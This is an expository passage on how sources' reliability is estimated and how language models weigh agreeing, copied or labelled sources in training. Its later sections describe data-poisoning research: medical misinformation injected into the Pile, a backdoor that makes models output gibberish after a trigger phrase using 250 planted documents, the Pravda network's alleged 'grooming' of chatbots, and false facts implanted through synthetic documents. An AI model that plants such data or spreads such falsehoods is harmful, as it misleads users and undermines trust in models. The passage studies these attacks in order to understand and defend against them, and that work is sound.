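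According to Goldman, a dependent source adds weight to a claim only if it is more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one. A copier can be hard to predict without meeting this condition. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, and writes the opposite if he does. Nobody can be certain what he will write, and if Beth is good at logic, he will be right more often than wrong. But anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

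Sources can also be dependent without ever having been in contact with each other. Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, each right 90% of the time. Millions of people use one method and conclude that a certain chicken is male, while one person uses the other and concludes that it is female. If nobody ever misapplies a method, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Similarly, three travel writers who had all read the same worn plaque would provide little more evidence than one, even if they had never read each other's work.

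### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

The calculations so far assumed the figures 0.9 and 0.6. Someone who knew the right dates for a sample of bridges could measure each source's reliability by counting its correct answers. Without those dates, the problem looks circular, because we need the right dates to find the reliable sources and the reliable sources to find the right dates.

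Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to estimate the true responses and each observer's error rates together. They were interested in errors in patients' medical records, where the true response is often unavailable. Their method starts with a rough guess at the truth, uses it to estimate how often each observer is wrong, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats.

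Suppose that an archive, a guidebook and a travel site each give an opening date for the same ten bridges, and that only two years are in dispute for each bridge. All three sources agree about two of the bridges. The archive is alone in its answer once, the guidebook three times and the travel site four times. One round of a simplified version goes like this:

1. Take the majority's answer for each bridge as the truth.
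2. Score each source against those answers. The archive matches nine out of ten, the guidebook seven and the travel site six, so their estimated reliabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these figures to recalculate the probability of each date. For the bridge where the archive stands alone, the odds for its date are 9 ÷ (7/3 × 3/2) = 18/7, a probability of 0.72. The majority was against the archive, but the weighted answer favours it.
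4. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of the dates it gave. The archive now has 0.89, the guidebook 0.64 and the travel site 0.50.

The next round starts from the new reliabilities, and the process stops when the figures hardly change. Ten bridges would be far too few in practice.

The full method keeps a table for each source instead of a single number. For every possible true answer, the table holds the probability of each answer the source might give, so it can capture particular confusions. *BayesPath* (2026) applied an adapted version to an AI model that names the organ shown in a tissue slide. It recovered the model's main mistakes, such as labeling heart as muscle, without using the correct labels.

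A pattern of agreement can't always show which answers are true. In the example with ten bridges, the pattern would fit just as well if the sources were wrong 90%, 70% and 60% of the time and the other year was correct for every bridge. The method avoids this reading only because it starts from the majority's answers. People who use it often add outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, combined the labels of two language models, starting from 400 human labels and assuming that the models were usually right.

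The assumption that sources usually do better than chance is a weak form of default trust, and it matters for the reductionist's demand. A model has first-hand evidence of which pages agree, but it needs this assumption to infer reliability from agreement, and counting more agreeing pages won't establish it. The problem is less severe when a question has many possible answers, since independent errors would scatter instead of agreeing.

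### Knowledge-Based Trust and what followed

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied this kind of reasoning to much of the web. Search engines had traditionally judged websites by signals that mostly measure popularity, such as the links from other sites used in Google's PageRank. The Google team tried to judge websites by whether their facts were right. They used 16 extraction programs to collect 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

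By default, every website started with an accuracy of 0.8. The software estimated how likely each statement was to be true, reset each site's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeated the process. The programs that extracted statements from the websites made many more errors than the websites did, so the researchers estimated the programs' reliability separately. In an example in the paper, five programs read eight pages about Obama's nationality. Four pages gave the USA and two gave Kenya, but the programs' output contained twelve votes for each.

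In "Knowledge-Based Trust" (2015), Dong et al. gave trust scores to 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They checked a random sample of 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 to be trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, such as that a Hindi film was in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, 14 of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% for PageRank, while all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

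When the researchers set the starting accuracies by comparison with Freebase, a large outside database of facts, the average squared error of the estimated probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The researchers also used Freebase to judge which statements were true, so part of the improvement may come from using the same database for both.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses similar methods to choose documents for a language model's prompt. A model answers a set of questions separately from each source's documents. A weighted vote picks the answer to each question, and each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners. With N sources, a source with reliability w has a weight of Nw − 1 in the next vote, so a source that does no better than picking one of N answers at random has no influence.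 The process then repeats. With 200 questions for estimating reliability and 1,400 for testing, the method consistently did better than systems that ignored differences between sources. But the researchers built the sources themselves, varying only how often each was right, so the test didn't examine copying.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes a simpler approach, multiplying each document's relevance score by a reliability set in advance for its type of source. This requires knowing how reliable each type is, and Hwang and colleagues point out that a source's reputation may not match its accuracy. These systems weigh sources outside the model, so they don't show whether models weigh sources this way themselves. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, did not consistently adjust their confidence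 as Bayesian principles require.

### Errors that sources share

Copying can make the method of Dawid and Skene give badly wrong results. Suppose that the archive and the three travel sites all give dates for 100 bridges, again with two possible years for each. The archive has the correct year for 90 of them. The travel sites copied everything from one page, which has the correct year for 60. The three sites are always in the majority, so their estimated reliability is 100%. If the archive's errors are unrelated to theirs, it agrees with them on 58 bridges, and its estimated reliability is 58%. The next round can't correct this, because the method always accepts the dates from sources it rates 100% reliable, and adding more bridges wouldn't help either.

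Software can detect some copying by looking for shared mistakes, much as a teacher suspects two pupils who give the same strange wrong answer. Suppose two travel sites each date bridges correctly 60% of the time, and each bridge has ten equally likely wrong years. If the sites are independent, they give the same wrong year for a bridge 1.6% of the time. If one copies 80% of its dates from the other, they do so about 32% of the time. Each shared wrong date multiplies the odds of copying by about 20, while each shared right date multiplies them by only about 1.5.

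Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested this idea on 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They estimated the truth, the shops' accuracy and the probability of copying between shops together, and reduced the weight of any shop that had probably copied. They then compared the results with the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Share of author lists right |
|---|---|
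| Counting shops | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Allowing for copying only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Allowing for copying helped more than weighting by accuracy. Of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, the software found that 508 were probably dependent.

The results also give some support to the argument that people copy from sources they have found reliable. The ten most copied shops had an average estimated accuracy of 75%, compared with about 61% for 46 shops that the researchers examined more closely. But a vote among those ten shops alone got only 58% of the author lists right, so being widely copied is weak evidence that what a source states is true.

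This kind of detection needs many claims from each pair of sources, so the bridge's date alone could not reveal copying. It also needs some idea of which shared claims are false. If most sites have copied an error, the error looks true and the copying looks like agreement between accurate sites. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava therefore allow for copying from the first round. Deliberately coordinated falsehoods are even harder to detect. *Knowledge-Based Trust* did not allow for copying between websites, because nobody had made the detection methods work for billions of pages.

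### Reliability that varies by subject

The method of Dawid and Skene also assumes that a source's error rates are the same for every item (*Online Crowdsourcing*, 2015). But a travel site may be excellent on ferry times and poor on history. Suppose 900 of its claims are about ferries and hotels, with 95% right, and 100 are opening dates of bridges, with 60% right. Its overall reliability is then 91.5%, slightly better than the archive's 90%. If we use that figure instead of 60% for the page that the travel writers copied, the probability that the bridge opened in 1932 drops from 0.86 to 0.46.

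One remedy is to estimate reliability separately for each subject, though there may be too few claims to do so. In the data for *Knowledge-Based Trust*, 74% of pages supplied fewer than five statements. The paper's method can treat a single property on a single page as a source, and merge it with others from the same website when there is too little data. Merging reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.090, but slightly increased it, from 0.054 to 0.059, when the starting accuracies had already been set from Freebase.

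This is a practical version of the generality problem. The class "claims on this website" is large enough to measure, but it mixes ferry times with history. The relevant class is "opening dates of bridges on this website", which may contain only four claims. Even if someone checked those four against city records and found three right, the usual 95% confidence interval for the site's reliability on such dates would run from about 19% to 99%.

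## When agreement within the corpus is not a sign of truth

Four claims about bridges are too few to measure a travel site's reliability. But if several sites give the same date, a reader may feel she doesn't need to know how reliable each one is, because it would be a strange coincidence if they all gave the same wrong date. The philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the best-known version of this argument in 1946.

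### Witnesses who tell the same story

Lewis imagines several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story. But a false witness could have told any of a vast number of other stories, so Lewis concludes that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). He compares such agreement to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

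Suppose a bridge opened in one of 100 equally likely years. Each witness gives the right year 10% of the time, and the errors spread evenly over the other 99 years. After one report, the year it gives has a 10% probability of being right. If a second independent witness gives the same year, the probability rises to 55%, and a third raises it to 93%, even though each witness is wrong nine times out of ten.

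Lewis's example has influenced coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. Critics object that two systems of belief can each be perfectly coherent and still contradict each other. Most leading coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. A model trained only on text has no such experience.

### Credibility and independence

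Lewis thought that agreement adds nothing unless each witness already has at least a little credibility. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985. He held that enough agreement would support a story even if none of the witnesses had any initial credibility, as long as they were independent.

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, sided with Lewis and generalised an earlier proof by Michael Huemer. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports of it. If the first report has no credibility, it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged:

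P(A | E₁) = P(A).

Its likelihood ratio is then 1. If the same holds for the second report and the two are independent, their combined ratio is also 1, and a thousand such reports would have the same combined ratio. In the example with 100 years, witnesses who pick a year at random are right 1% of the time. If three of them agree, the probability that their year is correct is still 1%.

The proof needs a strict definition of independence. Suppose that two witnesses belong to the same group. There is a 1% chance that everyone in the group tells the truth. Otherwise, each member separately picks a false year at random. After one report, the probability that its year is correct is still 1%. A second, matching report raises it to 50%, because liars who choose separately would rarely choose the same year. Neither witness has influenced the other, but their reports are not strictly independent,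 since both depend on which kind of group it is. So BonJour's claim can hold in special cases. Some philosophers, including Poston (2021) in *Coherence & Confirmation*, also doubt that probability theory is the right way to judge his claim.

The example still assumes that liars don't coordinate, a condition Lewis also insisted on. He pointed out that if agreement alone were evidence, unreliable reporters could give us good reason to believe their stories just by meeting to make them match. Olsson adds that if one witness slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence but still counts.

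Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that even when witnesses are independent and partly reliable, no general measure of how well reports fit together guarantees that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true. One difficulty is that agreement is more striking when the claim is more specific, but specific claims are less likely to begin with. Two witnesses who both name Steve as the robber agree more strikingly than two who both say it was Steve, Martin or David, but if the suspects are equally likely, the vaguer claim starts out three times as probable.

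### Why training might favour the truth

Some researchers have hoped that training applies something like Lewis's argument automatically. Software can use a model that gives a text a probability of p to store that text in about −log₂ p bits. Lowering the loss therefore amounts to compressing the corpus. According to the minimum description length principle, the best theory M of some data D is the one that minimises

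L(M) + L(D | M),

where L(M) is the length of the theory and L(D | M) is the length of the data once we have the theory.

Correct arithmetic compresses well, because a few rules produce every right answer. Random mistakes follow no rule, so a model would have to store each one separately. If each of 5,000 mistakes could take 16 equally likely forms, storing them would take 20,000 bits. The model might therefore learn the rules and treat the mistakes as noise.

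Because a false rule can be as short as the true one, the same reasoning suggests that training would not protect a model against a coherent falsehood, a false claim or set of claims that many documents state consistently.

### Krestnikov's experiments

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested these predictions by training models from scratch on contradictory mathematics. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears twice with its working, once solved correctly and once wrongly. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, where the right answer is 2x + 15. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

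For each problem with random errors, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have produced, 12 on average. The score is the correct solution's share of the total probability:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong solutions].

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%, regardless of how many forms the errors could take. The last column of the table shows how often the model ranks the correct solution above a single wrong one, which is a more common measure.

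| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Pairwise accuracy, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

At 86 million parameters, training did favour the truth over random errors, by nine points. A second corpus, in which the correct and wrong solutions belonged to different problems, gave 59.4% at that size. The smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus, but their scores below 50% don't show a preference for errors either, since small models assign probability to answers that never occurred in training. On a related corpus with no errors, the correct share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million.

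Training did not favor the truth over the false rules. The correct shares were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and language models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Frequency then determined which solution the model favored. When solutions that followed the false rule made up 60% of the second corpus, a small model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict.

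### Why pairwise accuracy overstates the effect

Suppose a model gives half its probability to the right answer and divides the other half equally among ten wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets 5%, so the right answer wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, about four times the nine points in the full comparison.

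The first version of Krestnikov's paper relied on pairwise accuracy, and Krestnikov has since withdrawn two experiments as evidence for compression. One experiment picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, which seemed to show that unpredictable errors are hard to compress. But the correct share stayed almost the same, at 47.9% and 47.8%. With ten rules, pairwise accuracy reached 90% while the correct share fell to 38.7%.

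The other experiment used a false rule for multiplication that added a number from a fixed table. If training favoured whatever takes less storage, a longer table should have made the model favour the correct answer more. As the table grew from one number to 64, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% at 86 million parameters. Against all the wrong answers the table could produce, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hadn't learned the table spread its probability over many wrong answers, so the correct answer's share against any one of them was higher. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as something they measured.

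The table with one number is also an exception to the main result. It is a single coherent rule, because it adds the same amount to the first multiplication in every wrong solution. Yet the correct share was above 50% at every model size, from 55.6% in the largest to 62.6% in the smallest. Unlike the other rules, this one leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

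### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov repeated the comparison with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using problems that were not in their training text. The correct share was 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against one false rule. In a third condition, the size of the error varied from problem to problem, determined by the last digit of one of the numbers. The models could learn this pattern, and the correct share fell to 43.1–44.7%.

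A model with 474 million parameters still favored the correct answer, which had a share of 65.1% against the specific wrong answer that matched the false system. The models may only have become less confident in the correct answer. But the result fits the idea that errors do more damage when a model can predict them.

Krestnikov found a similar problem with real text after swapping names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs ranked the true version higher in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. Checks that connect different subjects may help. When the false mathematics included such checks, pairwise accuracy at 86 million parameters was 60.5%, compared with 51.4% without them, though Krestnikov did not measure the fuller score.

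All these models are far smaller than the ones people use, and Krestnikov makes no claims about those. The experiments are also weak evidence about facts such as the year a bridge opened. A few rules generate all the correct answers in arithmetic, but no rule generates that year. Storing the true year therefore takes a model as much capacity as storing a false one, unless other facts depend on it, such as the dates of anniversaries. If careless writers each made a different mistake, the true year could still be the most common one in the corpus. Its advantage would then come from frequency, and it would lose that advantage if they all made the same mistake.

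### Mistakes that many people make

Writers often make the same mistake without copying one another, because they picked it up from a shared source. Many people have heard the false claim that humans use only a tenth of their brains, and someone who repeats it on a website may never have read another page about it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2022 TruthfulQA test showed that models can reproduce common human falsehoods.

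Tong and colleagues also found that a frequent association can lead a model to an answer that the question rules out. They asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician on the Warner Bros. label who had not been associated with the All-Stars. Clapton had been, so the answer was Stewart. The model chose Clapton, possibly because its training text connected him with the label more often than Stewart.

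To test the effect of frequency directly, the researchers further trained three existing models on facts about 50 pairs of invented people, varying how unevenly the text repeated facts that were true of both people in a pair. The greater the imbalance, the more the models favoured the person they had seen more often with the fact in the question. The size of the effect differed widely between models. On the researchers' scale, it rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2. The repeated facts were true, so even accurate text can produce errors if it mentions some things far more than others.

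### Pages written by models

Language models can quickly spread a single error across many pages. Suppose a model trained on the four pages about the bridge gives 1923 a probability of 75%, and 1,000 travel sites each use it to write a page. If the software always picks the most probable year, all 1,000 pages will give 1923. If it picks years according to their probabilities, about 750 will give 1923 and 250 will give 1932. The second collection looks more like the work of independent writers because its pages disagree, but it contains no more evidence about the bridge than the first, since both are based on the same four pages.

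Using several models would only partly solve the problem, because developers train them on many of the same web pages. If a later model were trained on the new pages, its corpus would contain hundreds of statements that the bridge opened in 1923, whereas the earlier model's corpus contained three.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset, by adding medical misinformation that a model had written. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team produced 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Models trained on this data produced 4.8% more harmful content.

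That is a small increase, but NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. A developer who checks a random sample of a model's answers can also miss a planted error. If she tests the model on the dates of 1,000 bridges and someone has planted a false date for a different bridge, her results will look as good as before. Alber's team is developing a defence that compares medical statements with a structured database of biomedical knowledge, which helps only if the database doesn't contain the same error.

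### How much planted text it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a larger corpus did not dilute the effect of a fixed number of planted documents. The researchers trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on corpora that grew with the size of the model. In each corpus they scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

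It may take more than 250 pages to make a model believe a claim that the rest of its corpus contradicts. Souly and colleagues tested a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, and the models otherwise wrote normally. Ordinary documents presumably don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the rest of the corpus counteracts the planted ones. But thousands of pages give the right date for the Golden Gate Bridge, and they would counteract planted pages that give a false one. The false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted usually needed thousands of agreeing documents.

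The behaviour may not last, either. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether planted behaviours survive the later training that developers use to make a model safe and helpful.

If only four pages exist about an obscure bridge, a few dozen planted pages would easily outnumber the accurate ones, though no one has shown how many it would take to change what a model believes about such a subject.

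### The Pravda network

The best-known case of coordinated publishing that may affect chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites with links to the Kremlin. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a report on the network by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They therefore fail Lewis's condition of independence, much as the travel sites that copied one page did.

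NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by filling the web with falsehoods meant to reach training data or the search engines chatbots use.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers in which a chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to the network's sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the links to support disinformation.

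All 34 answers responded to narrow questions. Fourteen of the answers were to questions taken from NewsGuard, and 20 were to questions the researchers wrote to match details found only in the network's stories. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced no links to the network. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was mostly data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, where the chatbots used the network's pages because they found little else.

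The study is small, and developers have since replaced the chatbots it tested. Its main argument is that successful grooming would produce links to the network across all kinds of questions, but a publisher who deliberately targeted poorly covered subjects, or data voids, would produce the pattern the researchers found. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids, and Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that people can create data voids artificially.

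Neither study shows what the models learned in training. The chatbots could search the web, so a link to one of the network's sites shows that the chatbot found the page while answering, and a false claim may have come from the same search. To separate the effects of training from those of search, researchers would have to turn off search and compare models trained with and without the network's pages.

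A data void is also a problem for default trust. If only one group of sites covers a subject, a model's corpus may contain nothing that contradicts them. A non-reductionist might then have to allow the model to believe them just because nobody wrote a correction. A reader who knows that the 150 sites belong to one network can treat them as a single source and look for another. A model that trains on their pages weeks apart, without any indication of where each came from, has no such reason to discount their agreement.

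## Source labels and what models learn from them in training

Developers could show a model where each training document came from by attaching a source label, which is text that names the document's origin, such as a web domain. Adding these labels takes almost no work because the programs that collect web pages record each page's address.

A label gives only part of a claim's provenance, which is where the claim came from and who passed it on. For the date 1923 on a travel page, the label is the name of the travel site, but the provenance also includes the earlier page that the writer copied and whatever that page was based on. Labels on the four pages about the bridge would show that they came from four websites, but not that three of them took their date from the same place.

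### How a label could change what a model learns

Gradient descent applies the same update rule to every page, whatever its source label, but the effect of an update depends on weights that earlier pages have shaped.

Suppose that dates from archive pages recur elsewhere in the corpus, in anniversary notices, engineering reports and school essays, more often than dates from travel pages do. A model that treats the archives' dates as facts will predict those other documents better. Treating the travel sites' dates as facts will help less and will sometimes make predictions worse. Training should therefore favour weights that make more use of text with an archive's label. When an archive page then gives a date that is new to the model, the model may internalise it more than it would from a travel page, although nothing has confirmed that date.

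We can state this more exactly. Let g(d) be the gradient for a page d, which is a list showing how fast the loss on that page rises as each weight increases. Let g(q) be the same for a question q that the page could help to answer. A small update on the page, with step size η, changes the loss on the question by about

−η g(d) · g(q),

where the dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the product is large and positive, learning the page also improves the answer. If it is close to zero, the model gets better at reproducing the page and no better at the question. A label affects what a model internalises if it makes this product larger or smaller.

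Nobody has to identify the good sources for the model, but training favours text that helps predict other text, whether or not it is true. If a thousand pages repeat a conspiracy theory, learning from the website that started it will help the model predict all of them.

### Two invented news sites

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this idea on GPT-3. The researchers made up 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave different accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, each matching one of the two accounts. The researchers defined a source's reliability as the share of these descriptions that matched it. They then asked the model what each of the other 20 chatbots did, for which the training text had included only the two conflicting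 reports.

| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model chose its answer far more often than three times in four. This is a good policy when only one answer is allowed, because always choosing TechNews's answer would be right 75% of the time, while choosing it three times in four would be right only 62.5% of the time.

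The test only required the model to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had to behave like the chatbot, but their early results were inconclusive. The same round of training included both the evidence about the two sources and the reports about the 20 test chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show that a source's record changed how the model later learned from that source.

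### Random labels in two stages

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, separated those two steps. They worked mainly with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing each person's name with a random alias. A line such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" stated that xyz was Cleopatra, and the random string at the start served as its source label. Because the string was random, the model could not have learned in pretraining how reliable it was, as it might have with a name like TechNews, which sounds like a good authority on chatbots.

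1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of this kind under two labels, together with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions under the reliable label and never fitted those under the unreliable one. If an unreliable definition identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else.
2. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases under the same two labels, without any questions or answers.

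The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the definition, regardless of the definition's label. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable label. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with fresh labels and aliases.

The second stage did not reward this preference, because it contained no questions to answer. The loss on the definitions was also nearly the same for both labels, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of statement about equally well. It still used the definitions with the reliable label more when answering questions.

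The effect first became noticeable in a model with one billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. That may be partly because the task requires facts that small models haven't learned. A model can't detect that an answer is wrong for Socrates unless it has learned something about Socrates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in three other families of language model, in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier, so it isn't specific to one model or even to language.

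The effect depended on word order. When the person's name came before the alias, the effect disappeared on questions that asked directly who the alias was. This is probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Real web pages state facts in either order, so the effect may be less consistent on ordinary text.

### Two possible explanations

One explanation is the dot product described above. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how closely the gradients for definitions aligned with those for matching questions, using aliases that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were better aligned under the reliable label. Earlier theory suggests that training on small batches favours weights for which the gradients from different batches agree. Consistent with this, the preference for reliably labelled definitions weakened as the batches grew, and it effectively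 disappeared when each update used the whole training set. But performance on everything else fell too, so this is weak evidence that batch size was the cause.

The other possible explanation is that the model stores statements from the two labels in slightly different ways and learns to draw mainly on those from the reliable one. It would then store new statements under a familiar label in the same way as earlier statements under that label.

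The researchers also tried to tell from the model's internal activity, while it answered a question, which label the alias's definition had carried, but they couldn't with the usual word order. The model therefore probably wasn't retrieving the source and then using it to judge the claim, as a person might. If it had learned to treat the sources differently, it did so without keeping an accessible record of which source a claim came from.

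### The unfamiliar label

The second stage also included definitions under a third label that was new to the model. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under this label than with those under the reliable one.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain this result. A sensible hearer trusts a witness with a perfect record at least as much as a stranger. After 20 passes through the old aliases, the model may have associated both familiar labels with them so closely that it learned new aliases more easily under a new label. When the researchers trained the model on all the text in one stage instead of two, it did learn better under the reliable label than under the new one.

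The result weakens the claim that the model had learned to trust the reliable label. Of the two familiar labels, the model favored the reliable one, but perhaps more because it discounted the bad source than because it gave credit to the good one.

### Marking the text worth remembering

A label can also influence what a model stores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birthdays, universities and employers. They estimated that the models stored about one bit of information per parameter after 100 exposures to each person's details.

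They then diluted these useful biographies with junk biographies, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. The junk biographies were drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that most of them never appeared. Although each useful person still appeared 100 times, the models stored up to 20 times less information about them than without the junk. When every useful biography began with a special marker, the models stored half as much as without the junk. When each useful person appeared 300 times, models trained on marked text stored as much as models trained without junk had after 100 appearances, while models trained on unmarked text still stored only a third as much.

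Nobody told the models what the marker meant. They could learn its meaning because the people in marked biographies appeared repeatedly, while those in the junk data rarely did. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a domain name at the start of each web page would work the same way, and that models would learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge.

But the junk in this experiment wasn't false. It did harm because it was varied and almost never repeated. Junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm. The marker therefore separated text worth remembering from text that wasn't, and by that standard a website that repeats one false date on hundreds of pages is worth remembering.

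### When credible names made no difference

The labels in these experiments earned their standing from other text in the same training. Appendix A of the study by Slocum and colleagues tested the kind of credibility that a page claims for itself, by mentioning well-known people and institutions. The researchers took the synthetic documents they had used to implant false facts and had a language model rewrite them in four ways, changing as little else as possible:

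- Well-known, credible people and institutions replaced the invented ones.
- Believable invented names replaced the originals.
- All affiliations and other signs of credibility disappeared.
- Everyday language replaced technical language.

The first three changes made almost no difference to how much the models believed the false facts. Everyday language lowered belief on some tests, especially one that gives the model highly technical accounts of the fact. But rewriting the documents in everyday language also made them more generic, so the researchers couldn't tell whether belief fell because the documents had lost authority.

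In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the invented story in places, referred to the fact only vaguely and still had blanks where names should have been. Removing the contradictions or stating the fact more clearly and directly raised belief substantially. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

In these tests, a clear and consistent story did about as well without named authorities as with famous ones. This suggests that we can't count on a model to be suspicious of a claim because no reputable source supports it.

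### What could reconcile the results

Slocum and colleagues cite the work of Krasheninnikov and colleagues as the reason for their tests. The two sets of findings may seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in several ways that could explain why.

The models of Slocum and colleagues never had to choose between sources. All the synthetic documents about a fact agreed, and when the researchers changed the names, they changed them in every document. Berglund and colleagues instead gave their model two sources that contradicted each other about every chatbot, one of which had a better record. A model may believe a claim from any source when nothing contradicts it, and favor some sources over others only when they disagree.

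The labels also differed in predictive value. In the first stage of the experiment with aliases, the label at the start of a line always indicated whether that line would help with the questions. The name of a famous university in the middle of a web page is much less informative, because careless writers mention famous universities too. If models learn to use labels based on what those labels predict, they may never have learned in pretraining to give such mentions much weight.

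The number of documents could matter as well. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 per fact, several times as many as the more plausible facts needed, so better authorities may have had little further effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found only a small effect even though they had designed the labels to be as informative as possible.

Slocum and colleagues' procedure supports the idea that a label needs a track record in the training text to affect what a model believes. They put the same marker at the start of every synthetic document and on none of the ordinary web pages they mixed in. The marker therefore separated the false documents perfectly from the rest, but the models still internalised the false facts, though the marker made them less likely to bring those facts up in unrelated conversations. Nothing in the training text showed that statements under the marker were wrong, whereas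 the questions and answers about aliases repeatedly contradicted statements with the unreliable label.

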